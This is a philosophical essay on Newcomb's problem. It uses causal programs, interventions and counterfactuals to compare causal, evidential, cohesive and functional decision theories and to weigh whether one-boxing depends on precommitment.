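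Left to itself, this program never has the sprinkler on in the rain. Someone who forces the sprinkler on can still ask what happens when it rains. Koppel and Jackson use a similar example to point out that interventions let us talk about combinations that nobody could observe passively. The two-boxer's calculation relies on such a combination.

### Newcomb's problem in six lines

With a predictor that is 99% accurate, Newcomb's problem looks like this:

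```
error      = true with probability 0.01
rule       = "one" or "two", depending on the agent's background
prediction = rule, or the opposite of rule if error is true
contents   = $1,000,000 if prediction is "one", otherwise $0
act        = rule
payoff     = contents, plus $1,000 if act is "two"
```

A decision rule normally maps what an agent observes to what she does. Here every agent sees the same closed box, so a rule that doesn't randomise can only be "take one" or "take both". Whatever gave the agent her rule, such as her upbringing or a course in decision theory, is part of the background. The act comes after the prediction, and the line of the program that computes the prediction does not refer to the act, so nothing in the program works backward in time.

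Koppel's account amounts to replacing the second line with a constant and running the program forward.

- **do(rule = one).** The predictor forecasts one-boxing and fills the box unless it makes an error, so the expected payoff is $990,000.
- **do(rule = two).** The predictor forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty unless it makes an error, so the expected payoff is $11,000.

Neither calculation starts from an observed outcome, so both are interventional in Pearl's scheme. Koppel is right that an agent can arrive at one-boxing without a counterfactual in the narrow sense of the word.

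The calculation is the same as EDT's. In this program, the agent's rule determines her act and affects the forecast, and nothing else connects the act to the forecast. Learning that someone is a one-boxer therefore changes the odds of a one-boxing forecast by the same amount as making her one. The two calculations would give different results if the predictor looked only at people's schooling, and schooling also shaped their decision rules. One-boxers would still be much richer on average. But changing an agent's rule in the program would not change her schooling or the forecast, so she would get $1,000 more with the two-boxing rule. Forward reasoning about the rule supports one-boxing only if the rule itself affects the forecast.

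Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, works out how large that effect has to be. His model has a variable for the decision theory that an agent follows, and he imagines a policy-maker who could change it, for instance through education. The predictor may use facts such as age and schooling, which the agent's decision theory does not affect, but also her eye movements or neural activity, which it might. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast when the policy-maker switches an agent from EDT to CDT. If the agent's beliefs are correct and the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, the switch gains her x and costs her z × Δ on average. EDT therefore does better when

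Δ > x/z.

With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. In the six-line program, changing the rule from one-boxing to two-boxing raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast from 1% to 99%, so Δ is 0.98. The change loses an expected $980,000 and gains $1,000, so the expected payoff falls by $979,000. The condition also gives the familiar threshold of 50.05%. If the predictor reads either rule correctly with probability R, then Δ = R − (1 − R) = 2R − 1, which is greater than 0.001 when R is greater than 0.5005. But R now has to measure how reliably the forecast would follow a change in the agent's rule.

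Sjölander also considers rules that randomise. Suppose a rule has the agent take both boxes with probability p, and the predictor then forecasts two-boxing with probability q(p). The agent's expected payoff is x × p + z × (1 − q(p)), so the best p depends on how quickly q rises with p. A predictor that always forecast the more likely act would be easy to exploit, because an agent who took both boxes 49% of the time would always find the million and would average $1,000,490. Nozick's version blocks this strategy, since the Being leaves the box empty if it expects a random choice.

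### Replacing the line for the act

A two-boxer can run the same program forward but replace the fifth line instead, so that the act is "one" or "two" regardless of the rule. The lines for the rule, the prediction and the contents stay the same. If the agent thinks she has the one-boxing rule with probability r, the box is full with probability 0.99 × r + 0.01 × (1 − r).

| Probability that her rule is one-boxing | Probability that the box is full | do(act = one) | do(act = two) |
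|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 100% | 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in every row. Sjölander's equations give the same result for any prizes and any predictor, because setting the act does not change the forecast.

The agent in the bottom row is certain that her rule is one-boxing, yet she is calculating what she would get by taking both boxes. The unaltered program never produces that combination, just as the sprinkler never runs in the rain unless somebody forces it on. A two-boxer sees no difficulty here, because an intervention by definition cuts a variable off from its usual cause. The forced act is the program's counterpart to Lewis's small miracle. A one-boxer can answer that nobody will force the agent's choice. Her act will come from her rule, whichever rule she has, so she has little reason to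 care about a calculation in which it comes from something else.

Both calculations follow the order of the program, but only the two-boxer's starts from the agent's present situation. The one-boxer's starts at the line that set her rule, which has already run by the time she is looking at the boxes. This causes no technical problem. In the programming language that Tavares and colleagues designed, an intervention changes a variable at the point where the program defined it, and every later value that depends on it changes too, which they call retroactive updating. If a program sets x to 0 and y to x + 1, then supposing that x had been −1 makes y equal to 0, even though y was already computed as 1. It is less clear that a person may treat her own decision rule in this way, and Leong replied that the interesting case is the agent who never had the chance to precommit.

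### Running the program twice

Suppose the agent has taken both boxes and found $1,000, and she wonders what she would have had if she had one-boxed. This is a counterfactual in the narrow sense. She can answer it with a twin network, a method that Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced in 1994. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) gives a recipe, which carries over to programs as follows.

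1. Copy the program, and mark each variable in the copy with a star.
2. Give the original and the copy the same random inputs.
3. In the copy, replace the line for the variable that is supposed to be different.
4. Keep only the runs in which the original matches what actually happened, and look up the answer in the copy.

According to *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*, the method requires that the inputs always determine a single outcome, which is true of programs without loops. In the grass example, suppose someone sees that the sprinkler is on and asks whether the grass would be wet if it had stayed off. The sprinkler runs only in dry weather, so the shared coin must have come up tails. In the copy there is neither rain nor sprinkler, so the probability of wet grass is 0, compared with 1/2 without the observation.

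In Newcomb's problem, the original and the copy share two background facts: whether the predictor erred and what produced the agent's rule. The agent took both boxes, so her rule was two-boxing. She got only $1,000, so the opaque box was empty and the predictor had forecast two-boxing, which means it made no error. So far she has only inferred background facts from what happened, and she must still decide which line to replace in the copy.

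If she replaces the line for the act, her rule in the copy is still two-boxing, so the forecast is too, the box is still empty, and she would have had $0. If she replaces the line for the rule, the predictor again makes no error, so it forecasts one-boxing and fills the box, and she would have had $1,000,000. Koppel and Jackson call something a but-for cause of an event if the event would not have happened without it. In this program, the agent's rule was a but-for cause of her missing the million, and her act was not.

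The same method covers the other three possible outcomes.

| What happened | Did the predictor err? | If only her act had been different | If her rule had been different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took both, got $1,000 | No | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Took both, got $1,001,000 | Yes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Took one, got $1,000,000 | No | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Took one, got $0 | Yes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If only the act differs, two-boxing pays $1,000 more in every row. If the rule differs, one-boxing pays far more whenever the predictor was right, which is 99% of the time. In the other 1% of cases, two-boxers have reason to be glad of their rule and one-boxers have reason to regret theirs.

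Before the boxes are open, the agent cannot know whether she is one of the rare cases. We can then compare the forward calculations with the counterfactual for a typical two-boxer:

| | Changing the act | Changing the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forward reasoning, before she opens the boxes | Two boxes better by $1,000 | One box better by $979,000 |
| Narrow counterfactual, after she took both and found $1,000 | One box would have paid $1,000 less | One box would have paid $999,000 more |

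Whether she reasons forward or counterfactually affects the amounts, but the better choice depends on which variable she changes. So if a two-boxer is making a mistake, it isn't that she uses too little or too much counterfactual reasoning.

Personal decision theory, which Sjölander proposes, supports the same conclusion. He defines it as choosing the act that would give this particular agent the highest payoff, given all the background facts about her. CDT, as he defines it, uses an average over the population. Personal decision theory assumes the agent already knows at least as much about her own case as any observation could tell her. It still recommends taking both boxes, because it sets the act and holds the forecast fixed.

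The narrow counterfactual requires an assumption that the forward calculation does not, about how the predictor's possible errors are related. The six-line program has a single error variable, so a predictor that reads the agent correctly as a two-boxer would also have read her correctly as a one-boxer, and a different rule would have earned her a certain $1,000,000. Suppose instead that the predictor has two separate 1% chances of error, one for one-boxers and one for two-boxers. We can then infer from her $1,000 that it read her correctly as a two-boxer, but not whether it would have read her correctly as a one-boxer, so her expected payoff under a different rule would have been $990,000.

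This case has the same structure as the dealer who switches hands: the two programs agree about every intervention but disagree about the counterfactual. Such cases are normal, because Bareinboim and colleagues prove that information about interventions almost never settles every counterfactual question. An agent who reasons forward about her rule does not need to know which program is right, and this counts in favour of Koppel's account.

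### Two variables for one choice

Koppel's own diagnosis was that the paradox depends on representing one choice twice. A conflict arises only if the agent can be a one-boxer when the predictor makes its forecast and a two-boxer when she reaches for the boxes. A program allows this only if her choice appears in two variables that can take different values. One remedy is to merge them:

```
error      = true with probability 0.01
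choice     = "one" or "two", depending on the agent's background
prediction = choice, or the opposite of choice if error is true
contents   = $1,000,000 if prediction is "one", otherwise $0
payoff     = contents, plus $1,000 if choice is "two"
```

The agent now has only one variable to set. She calculates the same expected payoffs as Koppel, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, and the two-boxer cannot state the rival calculation.

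But the merged variable needs an interpretation. If "choice" means the movement of the agent's hand, then in the program that movement affects an earlier forecast, an effect Sjölander excludes from his model as logically impossible. If it means something the agent settled before the forecast, then merging the variables assumes that she cannot then act differently, which a two-boxer denies. Koppel conceded that a diagram of his account looks identical to one of precommitment, but he thought it also accurately represented the ordinary problem.

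He told Leong that the problem calls for another device, which keeps both variables but restricts how anyone may change them. The device comes from his work with the computer scientist Daniel Jackson on what programmers mean when they say one piece of software depends on another. Roughly, A depends on B if a change to B can change A. This definition is useless unless we limit the changes, because if we may rewrite B so that it crashes the whole program, then everything depends on B. Koppel and Jackson call such a limit a super-specification, or super-spec.

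In one of their examples, a program stores a text and, separately, its length. An investigator suspects that texts longer than 1,000 characters make the program crash. She can't test this by changing the stored length to 1,001 while leaving a ten-character text in place, because the mismatch would crash the program even if her suspicion were wrong. A sensible super-spec permits only interventions that keep the text and its stored length matched.

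With a perfect predictor, a super-spec for Newcomb's problem could require the forecast and the act to agree. Changing the act alone would then be an invalid intervention, like changing the recorded length alone. In the two remaining cases, the agent gets $1,000,000 if the forecast and the act are both "one" and $1,000 if they are both "two". One-boxing therefore pays more, and reaching this conclusion doesn't require merging the variables or reasoning back from an outcome.

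If the predictor errs 1% of the time, the super-spec must change slightly, because the forecast and the agent's act sometimes disagree. The natural change is to require that the act match the rule and keep the 1% error rate. Setting the act then means setting the rule too, so the expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

### What could justify the restriction?

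Koppel and Jackson stress that a program's text usually does not contain enough information to settle which changes are permissible. They think this is unavoidable because the answer depends on people's purposes. A software engineer may assume that a failure in one part of a program cannot affect another part, while a security engineer who worries about attackers may refuse to assume this. The same holds for the six lines about the boxes. A one-boxer who adds a super-spec has made her assumption precise but has not yet justified it. A two-boxer can add a super-spec that lets only the act vary and get the opposite recommendation from the same program.

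An observed regularity is not enough to justify a rule against supposing exceptions to it. The sprinkler never runs in the rain, but we can sensibly ask what would happen if it did, and such a rule would only stop us from asking. The rule could also do harm. Suppose that in Nozick's example every carrier of the fatal gene had become a scholar and nobody else had. If the son insisted that his career and his father's gene must match in every situation he considers, he would choose baseball, even though his choice could not affect his father's gene.

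The case of the text and its length is different, because the length is the number of characters in the text. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) extends causal models to relations like this, which hold by definition or mathematically. In one example, the temperature is 35°C, or 95°F, and vulnerable people suffer heatstroke at 40°C or above. A researcher who works in Fahrenheit sets the temperature to 104°F. If the Celsius figure keeps its usual cause and stays at 35, no state of the world fits the model. Every statement about what would follow is then vacuously true, including both that people would suffer heatstroke and that they wouldn't. She must also "disconnect" the Celsius figure from its usual cause, so that it can rise to 40. The model then gives the sensible answer, heatstroke.

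Sometimes it is less obvious what to disconnect. Total cholesterol is the sum of several kinds, some harmful, such as LDL, and one beneficial, HDL. Someone who supposes that a patient's total is higher must let at least one kind rise with it. The patient's arteries get worse if LDL rises and better if HDL does. The parts must add up to the total, but that does not determine which kind rises.

We can treat the boxes in the same way. Suppose that the predictor is perfect, so the forecast must equal the act, and that the agent's rule is two-boxing. If we set the act to "one" and disconnect nothing, the forecast is still "two" and the model has no solution. "She would get a million" and "she would get nothing" are then both vacuously true. If we disconnect the forecast, the predictor expects one-boxing, for no reason, from someone whose rule is two-boxing. If we disconnect the rule instead, she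 was a one-boxer all along and the predictor read her correctly. She gets $1,000,000 either way, so the payoff, unlike the patient's arteries, does not depend on which we disconnect. But the forecast keeps an ordinary cause only if we disconnect the rule, and doing that amounts to Koppel's original calculation, in which the agent sets her rule. The super-spec therefore adds little support for that calculation.

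To get the two-boxer's answer, we have to drop the constraint that the forecast matches the act, and nothing in the usual story rules this out. The forecast and the act are separate events, so they can differ if the predictor makes a mistake, whereas 40°C and 104°F cannot differ because they are the same temperature. The one-boxer would have a stronger case for the constraint if the predictor ran the same calculation that the agent later uses to choose, since one calculation cannot have two different answers.

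## Does the forward account assume a commitment made in advance?

Chris Leong objected to Koppel by saying everyone agrees that you should precommit to one-boxing if you can, which means binding yourself to take one box before the predictor makes its forecast. Leong thinks the interesting case is someone who never had that chance. If Koppel's forward calculation works only for people who could precommit, Koppel has solved only the part of the problem that nobody disputes.

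Koppel answered that his graph fits the ordinary problem as well as it fits precommitment. In both cases something about the agent comes first, and arrows run from it to the forecast and to the act. He has a point, because a predictor that is right 99% of the time, and not by luck, must be detecting something that was already true of the agent when it made its forecast.

But the graph does not show what that something is, or whether the agent ever had any control over it. Someone who precommits knows about the boxes and chooses what the predictor will find. If she merely has a way of deciding, she may have absorbed it from her parents, and by the time she hears about the boxes she can no longer change what the predictor saw. The same graph describes both cases, so it doesn't settle whether an agent in the second may reason as if she were in the first.

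### Why causal decision theory favours binding

Suppose a causal decision theorist learns about the game a week before the predictor examines her, and a lawyer offers her a contract that will force her to take only the opaque box. Signing it is an ordinary cause of the forecast, because the predictor will take the contract into account. With a 99% accurate predictor, her expected payoff is $990,000 if she signs. If she doesn't sign, she can foresee that she will take both boxes and that the predictor will probably foresee it too, so her expected payoff is $11,000. She should therefore be willing to pay the lawyer up to $979,000.

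Once the predictor has set up the boxes, nothing she does affects their contents, and taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking one. If she signed the contract last week, she would now pay up to $1,000 to cancel it. But if the predictor had expected someone to sell her a way out, the contract would not have helped her, so she should have insisted on one she could not escape.

Economists call this pattern time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to adopt in advance is not the best thing to do when the time comes. A government would like kidnappers to believe that it never pays ransoms, but once they hold a hostage, paying may be less bad than refusing. On this reading, Newcomb's problem is an ordinary case of time inconsistency, except that it involves an unusual predictor. CDT advises the same person to bind herself to one box in advance and to take both boxes when she chooses, and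 this advice is consistent because it applies to different times. Her wishes don't change, unlike those of a dieter who plans to skip dessert and then orders it. She wants money throughout, and the only difference is how much she can still affect.

This explains why two-boxers are untroubled by precommitment, but it is less useful for Leong's case. The government existed before the kidnapping and could have adopted a policy. But someone who learns of the boxes after the predictor has filled them has no earlier plan that her present choice could conflict with.

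The two camps also agree about a variant in which contestants submit a short computer program to choose for them. A skilled reader examines each program, fills the boxes according to what it will choose, and then runs it. If the reader makes no mistakes, a one-boxing program earns $1,000,000 and a two-boxing program earns $1,000. Everyone should submit the one-boxing program, because what a contestant writes affects what the reader puts in the box. The camps would also agree about a harder version, in which the program first receives a signal showing whether the reader filled the boxes or somebody filled them at random. The best program takes one box if the reader filled them and both if they were filled at random.

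Suppose the computers break down after the contestants have handed in their programs, so the contestants have to press the buttons themselves. If the organisers void the session and start again whenever someone departs from her program, there is still nothing to argue about, since departing gains her nothing. But if the organisers drop that rule, a contestant whose program takes one box can press the button for both and leave with $1,001,000, so long as the reader looked only at the program. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has examined the person who will press the button. Like the program, she has already been read, and like its author, she is still working out what to do. People agree about the variant because it gives those two roles to different parties.

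Some one-boxers would say that with an infallible predictor the agent is only the program. She decided before the predictor examined her, and she carries out that decision when she reaches for the boxes. On this view she has no decision left to make at the boxes, so there is no dispute about what she should choose there. But if a choice stops being a decision once earlier events have settled it, then under determinism Leong's student has no decision to make about whether to study for Friday's test, and most of us would still recommend studying.

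### Was the choice already made?

*Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) argues that the agent has already decided but that CDT can still guide her. Spohn had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but the usual excuse for why two-boxers end up poorer, that the game rewards irrationality, eventually began to sound self-pitying to him.

His main step is to separate the decision from the act, which he illustrates with a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. The payment depends only on a brain scan of your intention, so you keep the money even if you never drink. But you can already see that you will have no reason to drink at noon, which makes it hard to intend to.

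Spohn answers that the scientist asked you to be decided by midnight, and that being decided includes refusing to reopen the question. In his graph, the decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and every arrow is an ordinary cause that runs forward in time. If you weigh the effects of the decision and not just those of drinking, the $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness, so you should decide to drink, and you then drink at noon.

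He treats the boxes in the same way, with the agent's decision causing both the forecast and the act. This is Koppel's program with the line for the rule relabelled as a decision. Spohn contrasts it with a graph that the philosopher Ellery Eells proposed in 1982, in which some unknown earlier factor influences both the predictor and the agent's decision. Once she knows her own decision, she learns nothing more about that factor or the forecast from her act, so she should take both boxes.

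A change to the smoking lesion case shows why the difference matters. In the original, a hidden condition causes the cancer, so a person who wants to smoke may as well do so. If the desire itself caused cancer, independently of smoking, it would be better not to have the desire. Spohn's case for one-boxing therefore requires the forecast to depend on the decision itself, and he says his whole argument depends on whether decisions can have side effects of this kind.

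An obvious objection is that the scientist in the toxin puzzle asks for an early decision, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem may start to think only when she is standing in front of the boxes. Spohn replies that even if she starts deliberating late, she may already have been committed to one box, simply by being rational, and her deliberation uncovers that commitment. He compares this to believing that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people believe without ever having considered it. He admits that being committed without having reflected sounds strange, and calls it the one weak part of his account.

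This is a serious weakness for Leong's question. Most people would answer the polar bear question instantly and in the same way, because the answer follows from their other beliefs, but their answers about the boxes are much less settled. Spohn himself defended two-boxing for decades, and he notes that Richard Jeffrey, whose work gave rise to EDT, changed his mind several times. If either man had a commitment all along, it is hard to say what it was. Spohn's formal model also places the agent at the moment of her first decision, which has to come before the forecast. The model gives good advice to a person at that moment, but someone already at the boxes can only find out whether she took it. Another reply to Spohn, *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, arrives at one-boxing without his graphs, by adding non-causal knowledge to an ordinary causal model.

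Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to repair the weak part by treating a decision as a process that extends from the predictor's interview to the final choice. They take the first stage of that process to be the common cause of the forecast and the act. They compare the process to a golf swing. Instructors insist on a good follow-through, although the ball has already left the club by then, because a golfer can't perform the parts of a swing separately. A golfer with a strained shoulder who swings intending to stop putting in effort once the ball has gone will keep hitting bad shots, even though stopping seems to dominate. If she has hit the ball well, stopping spares her shoulder, and if she has hit it badly, carrying on won't help.

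The comparison is a good argument against planning to stop, but it doesn't show that stopping affects the ball. If the golfer intends a full swing but eases off because of a sharp pain just after impact, the ball will fly exactly as it would have if she had finished the swing. A two-boxer can accept all of this, because she agrees that she would do better to arrive at the interview fully intending to take one box.

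Neal objects to both accounts that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a quite different conclusion. He means "can" in the everyday sense, which is compatible with determinism. His condition that the agent can think at length once the boxes are ready matters because any earlier thinking might influence the forecast, and CDT might then no longer clearly recommend two boxes. He mentions Peter Slezak's proposal that the predictor read the decision from brain signals that appear 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. Spohn's graph would fit that case perfectly, because the decision would come before the prediction. Neal finds it ridiculous to allow less than half a second between the prediction and the choice.

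Viger and colleagues accept that an agent may change her mind several times after the interview, but reply that the predictor can foresee this. They describe a woman who convinces herself that she will take one box, reasons that the predictor must have been convinced as well, and then takes both. She too gives telltale signs beforehand, so she finds the opaque box empty.

This explains how the predictor stays accurate, but it weakens the causal argument for one-boxing. If the woman makes up her mind only at the end, the predictor must have read something that leads to her decision, such as her temperament or the sort of argument that sways her, rather than the decision itself. That earlier factor influences both the forecast and the decision, as in Eells's graph, where a causal decision theorist takes both boxes. Spohn put the decision before the forecast to avoid this. Viger and colleagues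 would answer that a rational person's decision process is a unit, with no break between the earlier factor and the decision. However, an agent who is halfway through the process can choose only how it continues.

### From "I would have bound myself" to "I should act as if bound"

Even if the agent never had the chance to make a commitment, the fact that she would have made one might still be a good enough guide to what she should do.

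Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two senses of binding. One is an extra option, like the lawyer's contract, that takes the agent straight to the outcome of a plan. The other is willpower, the ability to make a plan and invariably carry it out. A causal decision theorist who plans to take one box needs the contract, because carrying out the plan by willpower alone would mean departing from CDT at the boxes.

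Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne used a story about Eve to defend theories that do badly only when people can't bind themselves in advance. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to her one at a time. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, but she will be expelled from Eden, and lose 10 units, if and only if she takes infinitely many pieces. Taking each piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and finishes at −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would stay in Eden with nearly all of the apple. They conclude that the story shows the value of being able to bind oneself, and that it doesn't count against standard decision theory.

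Meacham shows that a two-boxer can't defend missing out on the million in the same way. If the predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born, no contract she signs can influence it, so even a causal decision theorist who can bind herself to anything will take both boxes and get $1,000. He also rejects the general principle. A problem with an extra option is a different problem, and the fact that an agent would do well in one situation doesn't justify a theory's advice in another. We can't excuse the theory on the grounds that no rule could do better without binding, because some rules can.

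David Gauthier proposed one such rule in 1986. It counts a disposition to choose as rational if and only if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other. When a predictor rewards people who are disposed to take one box, this test favours that disposition. As *Why one-box?* points out, two-boxers also think that rationality is about winning. They can agree that someone would do better by following a theory that recommends one-boxing, but deny that taking one box is the better choice for someone already facing the boxes.

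The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge to raise a further difficulty. In it, a demon gives the million to anyone it believes is disposed to take both boxes. Before an agent knows whether she will meet this demon or the usual predictor, she can't say which disposition will earn her more. She can therefore truthfully say "I would have bound myself to one box" only if she would have thought the usual predictor more likely than the demon, or at least more lucrative.

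Meacham groups Gauthier's 1994 work on plans with proposals by Michael Bratman and Edward McClennen. These proposals can require Eve to stop taking pieces, at least if she has planned or committed herself to stopping beforehand. This approach accounts for someone who resolves to take one box before the predictor examines her and then does so, but not for someone who never made a plan, so Leong's objection fits it more exactly than it fits the other proposals.

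Meacham's own example of a better rule does not need a plan. He considers complete strategies, each of which specifies what to do in every decision problem an agent might face, and scores a strategy CS by

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

Here w ranges over the ways the world might be, iu is how much the agent initially valued each of them, and ic(w : CS) is how likely she initially thought w was on the supposition that she follows the strategy. She then performs whatever act the best strategy specifies for her present situation. Meacham calls this cohesive decision theory. It has an evidential version and a causal one, depending on how we read the supposition. In effect, the agent does what she would have bound herself to do at the outset, without needing willpower or an actual commitment.

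A critic may ask why she should defer to what she thought at the outset when she now knows more. Meacham answers that the strategy already takes her new knowledge into account in specifying what to do. If the critic means that the rational act is always the one with the highest expected utility by her current beliefs, the critic has simply assumed standard decision theory. Meacham rests his case on how well the rule's advice matches our intuitions across many problems. That is a reasonable way to defend a theory, but it means that "I should act as if bound" does not follow from "I would have bound myself". Accepting that step means adopting a new decision theory, so a two-boxer can refuse it without making a logical error.

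### Hearing about the boxes too late

Suppose that, without a woman's knowledge, a predictor studied her last week and last night either filled a box for her or left it empty. She first hears of Newcomb's problem this morning, when somebody explains the rules and shows her the boxes.

A causal decision theorist would tell her to take both boxes and say she has nothing to blame herself for. Lewis said that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to get a million. That is a good defense for this woman, but a weak one for someone who turned down the lawyer's contract last week.

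An evidential decision theorist would tell her to take one box and need not mention commitment, because her choice is evidence about the forecast whether or not she committed herself in advance. Leong's objection therefore addresses only the argument for one-boxing that starts by setting her decision rule, and other arguments would remain even if it succeeded.

One of these is the main argument of *Two-boxing is irrational*, which concerns someone who has decided to take both boxes but has not yet reached for them. She expects the opaque box to be empty. Her aim can't be simply to get more than nothing, because she believes that she will also get more than nothing if she takes one box. She can only say that she wants more than she *would* get by taking one box. The article holds that such an aim justifies an act only if it leads to another aim that she can state without the "would". For example,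 a businessman who wants to earn more than his rival would have earned in his place, and who estimates that amount at $1 million, thereby acquires the plain aim of earning more than $1 million, which rules out an easy deal worth $900,000. The two-boxer thinks that she would get nothing by taking one box, so her plain aim is to get more than nothing, and this gives her no reason to prefer two boxes.

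The argument doesn't require a commitment made before the forecast, but it requires that principle about aims. A causal decision theorist has little reason to accept the principle, because she thinks choosing well means comparing what would happen under each option.

Koppel's account offers the woman less direct help. She already has some way of deciding, and people with the one-boxing kind usually find a million, but from this she learns only which kind it would be good to have. Spohn would ask her to deliberate and discover that she was a one-boxer all along. Viger and colleagues would tell her to follow through and take one box, because whatever she does next will come from a process whose early signs the predictor has already read. If she fell ill and a friend took her place at the last minute, they would tell the friend to take both boxes and hope that the woman was a steadfast one-boxer,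 because the predictor never studied the friend. They complain that the standard argument for two boxes applies equally to both people. A two-boxer would say that it should, since neither of them can affect what is in the box.

Cohesive decision theory gives the woman the most definite instructions for acting on a commitment that she never made. Since it recommends whatever she would have bound herself to at the outset, its causal version depends on when the predictor did its work:

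| | Forecast made last week | Forecast made before she was born |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| EDT | One box | One box |
| Cohesive theory, causal version | One box | Both boxes |
| Cohesive theory, evidential version | One box | One box |

In the last column, a causal decision theorist would never have committed herself to taking one box, however early someone had offered her the contract, so she doesn't have even a hypothetical commitment to honour. Spohn's argument doesn't apply either, because an unborn person has not decided anything. Viger and colleagues still recommend taking one box because, they argue, the predictor has foreseen the chain of causes that leads to her choice.

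To follow the cohesive rule, the woman works out what each strategy would lead to and scores it using her beliefs from before she had any relevant evidence. This does not require counterfactual reasoning in the narrow sense. But she has to evaluate her options from a time when she did not face the choice. Leong is right that this is a substantial assumption, and reasoning forward from strategies to outcomes does not remove it.

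## Does the agent set an act or a decision rule?

Our advice to the woman who first hears about the boxes this morning depends on whether she may imagine changing her act or her way of deciding. The six-line program had a separate line for each because we chose to write it that way. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a kind of causal graph that separates the two by definition, and classifies decision theories partly by which one the agent chooses.

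### A node for the decision rule

In a causal graph, each node stands for a variable, and an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. A graph of Newcomb's problem has nodes for the act, the forecast and the payoff, with arrows from the act and the forecast to the payoff. The act and the forecast usually match even though neither influences the other, so the graph also needs a node for something that influences both.

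A mechanised causal graph gives every ordinary variable V one extra parent, written Ṽ, which stands for V's mechanism. The value of Ṽ fixes how likely each value of V is, given V's other causes. In Newcomb's Problem, D is the agent's act and D̃ is her decision rule. P is the forecast, and its mechanism P̃ is the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing. The act and the forecast usually match because an arrow runs from D̃ to P̃. A one-boxing rule sets P̃ to 99%, and a two-boxing rule sets it to 1%.

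Leaving out the payoff's own mechanism, which makes no difference here, the whole graph consists of two routes from the rule to the money:

```
decision rule → act → payoff
decision rule → forecast mechanism → forecast → payoff
```

MacDermott and colleagues recommend drawing the arrow to every accurate prediction from the agent's rule rather than from her act. Otherwise, the arrows would form a circle whenever the agent could see the prediction and respond to it.

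### Three calculations on one graph

An agent can use this graph to score her options in three ways. Write U for the payoff and E for its expected value.

- **Conditioning on the act**, E[U | D = d]. The act affects the payoff directly. It is also evidence about the rule, and so about the forecast. Both connections count, and one-boxing scores higher. This is EDT.
- **Intervening on the act**, E[U | do(D = d)]. The intervention cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the act is no longer evidence about the rule or the forecast. Only the direct effect on the payoff remains, and two-boxing scores $1,000 more. This is CDT.
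- **Intervening on the rule**, E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]. The change spreads forward along both routes, through the act and through the forecast. One-boxing scores higher, with no inference back from the act.

The figures are the ones the six-line program gave, and the first and third calculations again agree. An evidential theorist reasons backward from the act to the rule, then forward to the forecast, while someone who sets the rule starts from the rule and reasons only forward.

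The calculations also differ in what the agent has to know. For EDT, the agent only needs to observe what similar people chose and what they got. The two interventions belong to the second of Pearl's levels, so in principle an experiment could supply the answers. MacDermott and colleagues describe the experiment for acts as a randomised trial in which the predictor cannot foresee who will receive which instruction. For example, an investigator could wait until the predictor has filled the boxes for a thousand people, then toss a coin for each person to decide whether they must take one box or both. Those who take both will leave with about $1,000 more on average.

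To test decision rules, the investigator would instead assign them at random, for example by training half of the people as one-boxers and half as two-boxers before the predictor examines them. The one-boxers would then leave with about $979,000 more.

Setting the rule requires only an ordinary notion of causation, because a decision rule can be a physical state of a brain, and a predictor can examine brains. *Decision theory*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, made the same point about an agent that sets its "innards", meaning the physical circuitry between what it perceives and what it does. Such an agent takes one box because the predictor scans its circuitry and would have made a different forecast if that circuitry had been different.

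### Six decision theories

MacDermott and colleagues classify these calculations along two dimensions. The first is whether the agent evaluates an option by conditioning on it, by intervening in a physical causal model, or by intervening in a "logical-causal" model, in which changing a computation changes its result wherever it is run. The second is whether she picks an act based on what she has observed (updateful) or picks a rule without conditioning on her observations (updateless).

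| Theory | How the agent scores an option | Standard Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act | One box |
| CDT | Sets the act in a physical model | Two boxes |
| Updateful FDT | Sets the act in a logical-causal model | One box |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the rule | One box |
| Updateless CDT | Sets the rule in a physical model | One box |
| FDT | Sets the rule in a logical-causal model | One box |

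Only ordinary CDT recommends two boxes. The other five theories in the table recommend one, but this doesn't show that one-boxing has more support, because the table lists every combination of the two dimensions, whether or not anyone defends it. For example, MacDermott and colleagues believe they are the first to describe updateful FDT.

Updateful FDT is odd because the agent sets her act and still takes one box. The usual arrow from the rule to the act is reversed, on the grounds that choosing an act logically settles what her rule was. Changing the act therefore changes the rule, which changes the forecast. MacDermott and colleagues see a resemblance to Spohn's theory. Spohn's simplest graph has an arrow from the act to the forecast, which looks like backward causation. He explains it as a "shadow arrow" that remains when the decision that caused both is left out of the graph.

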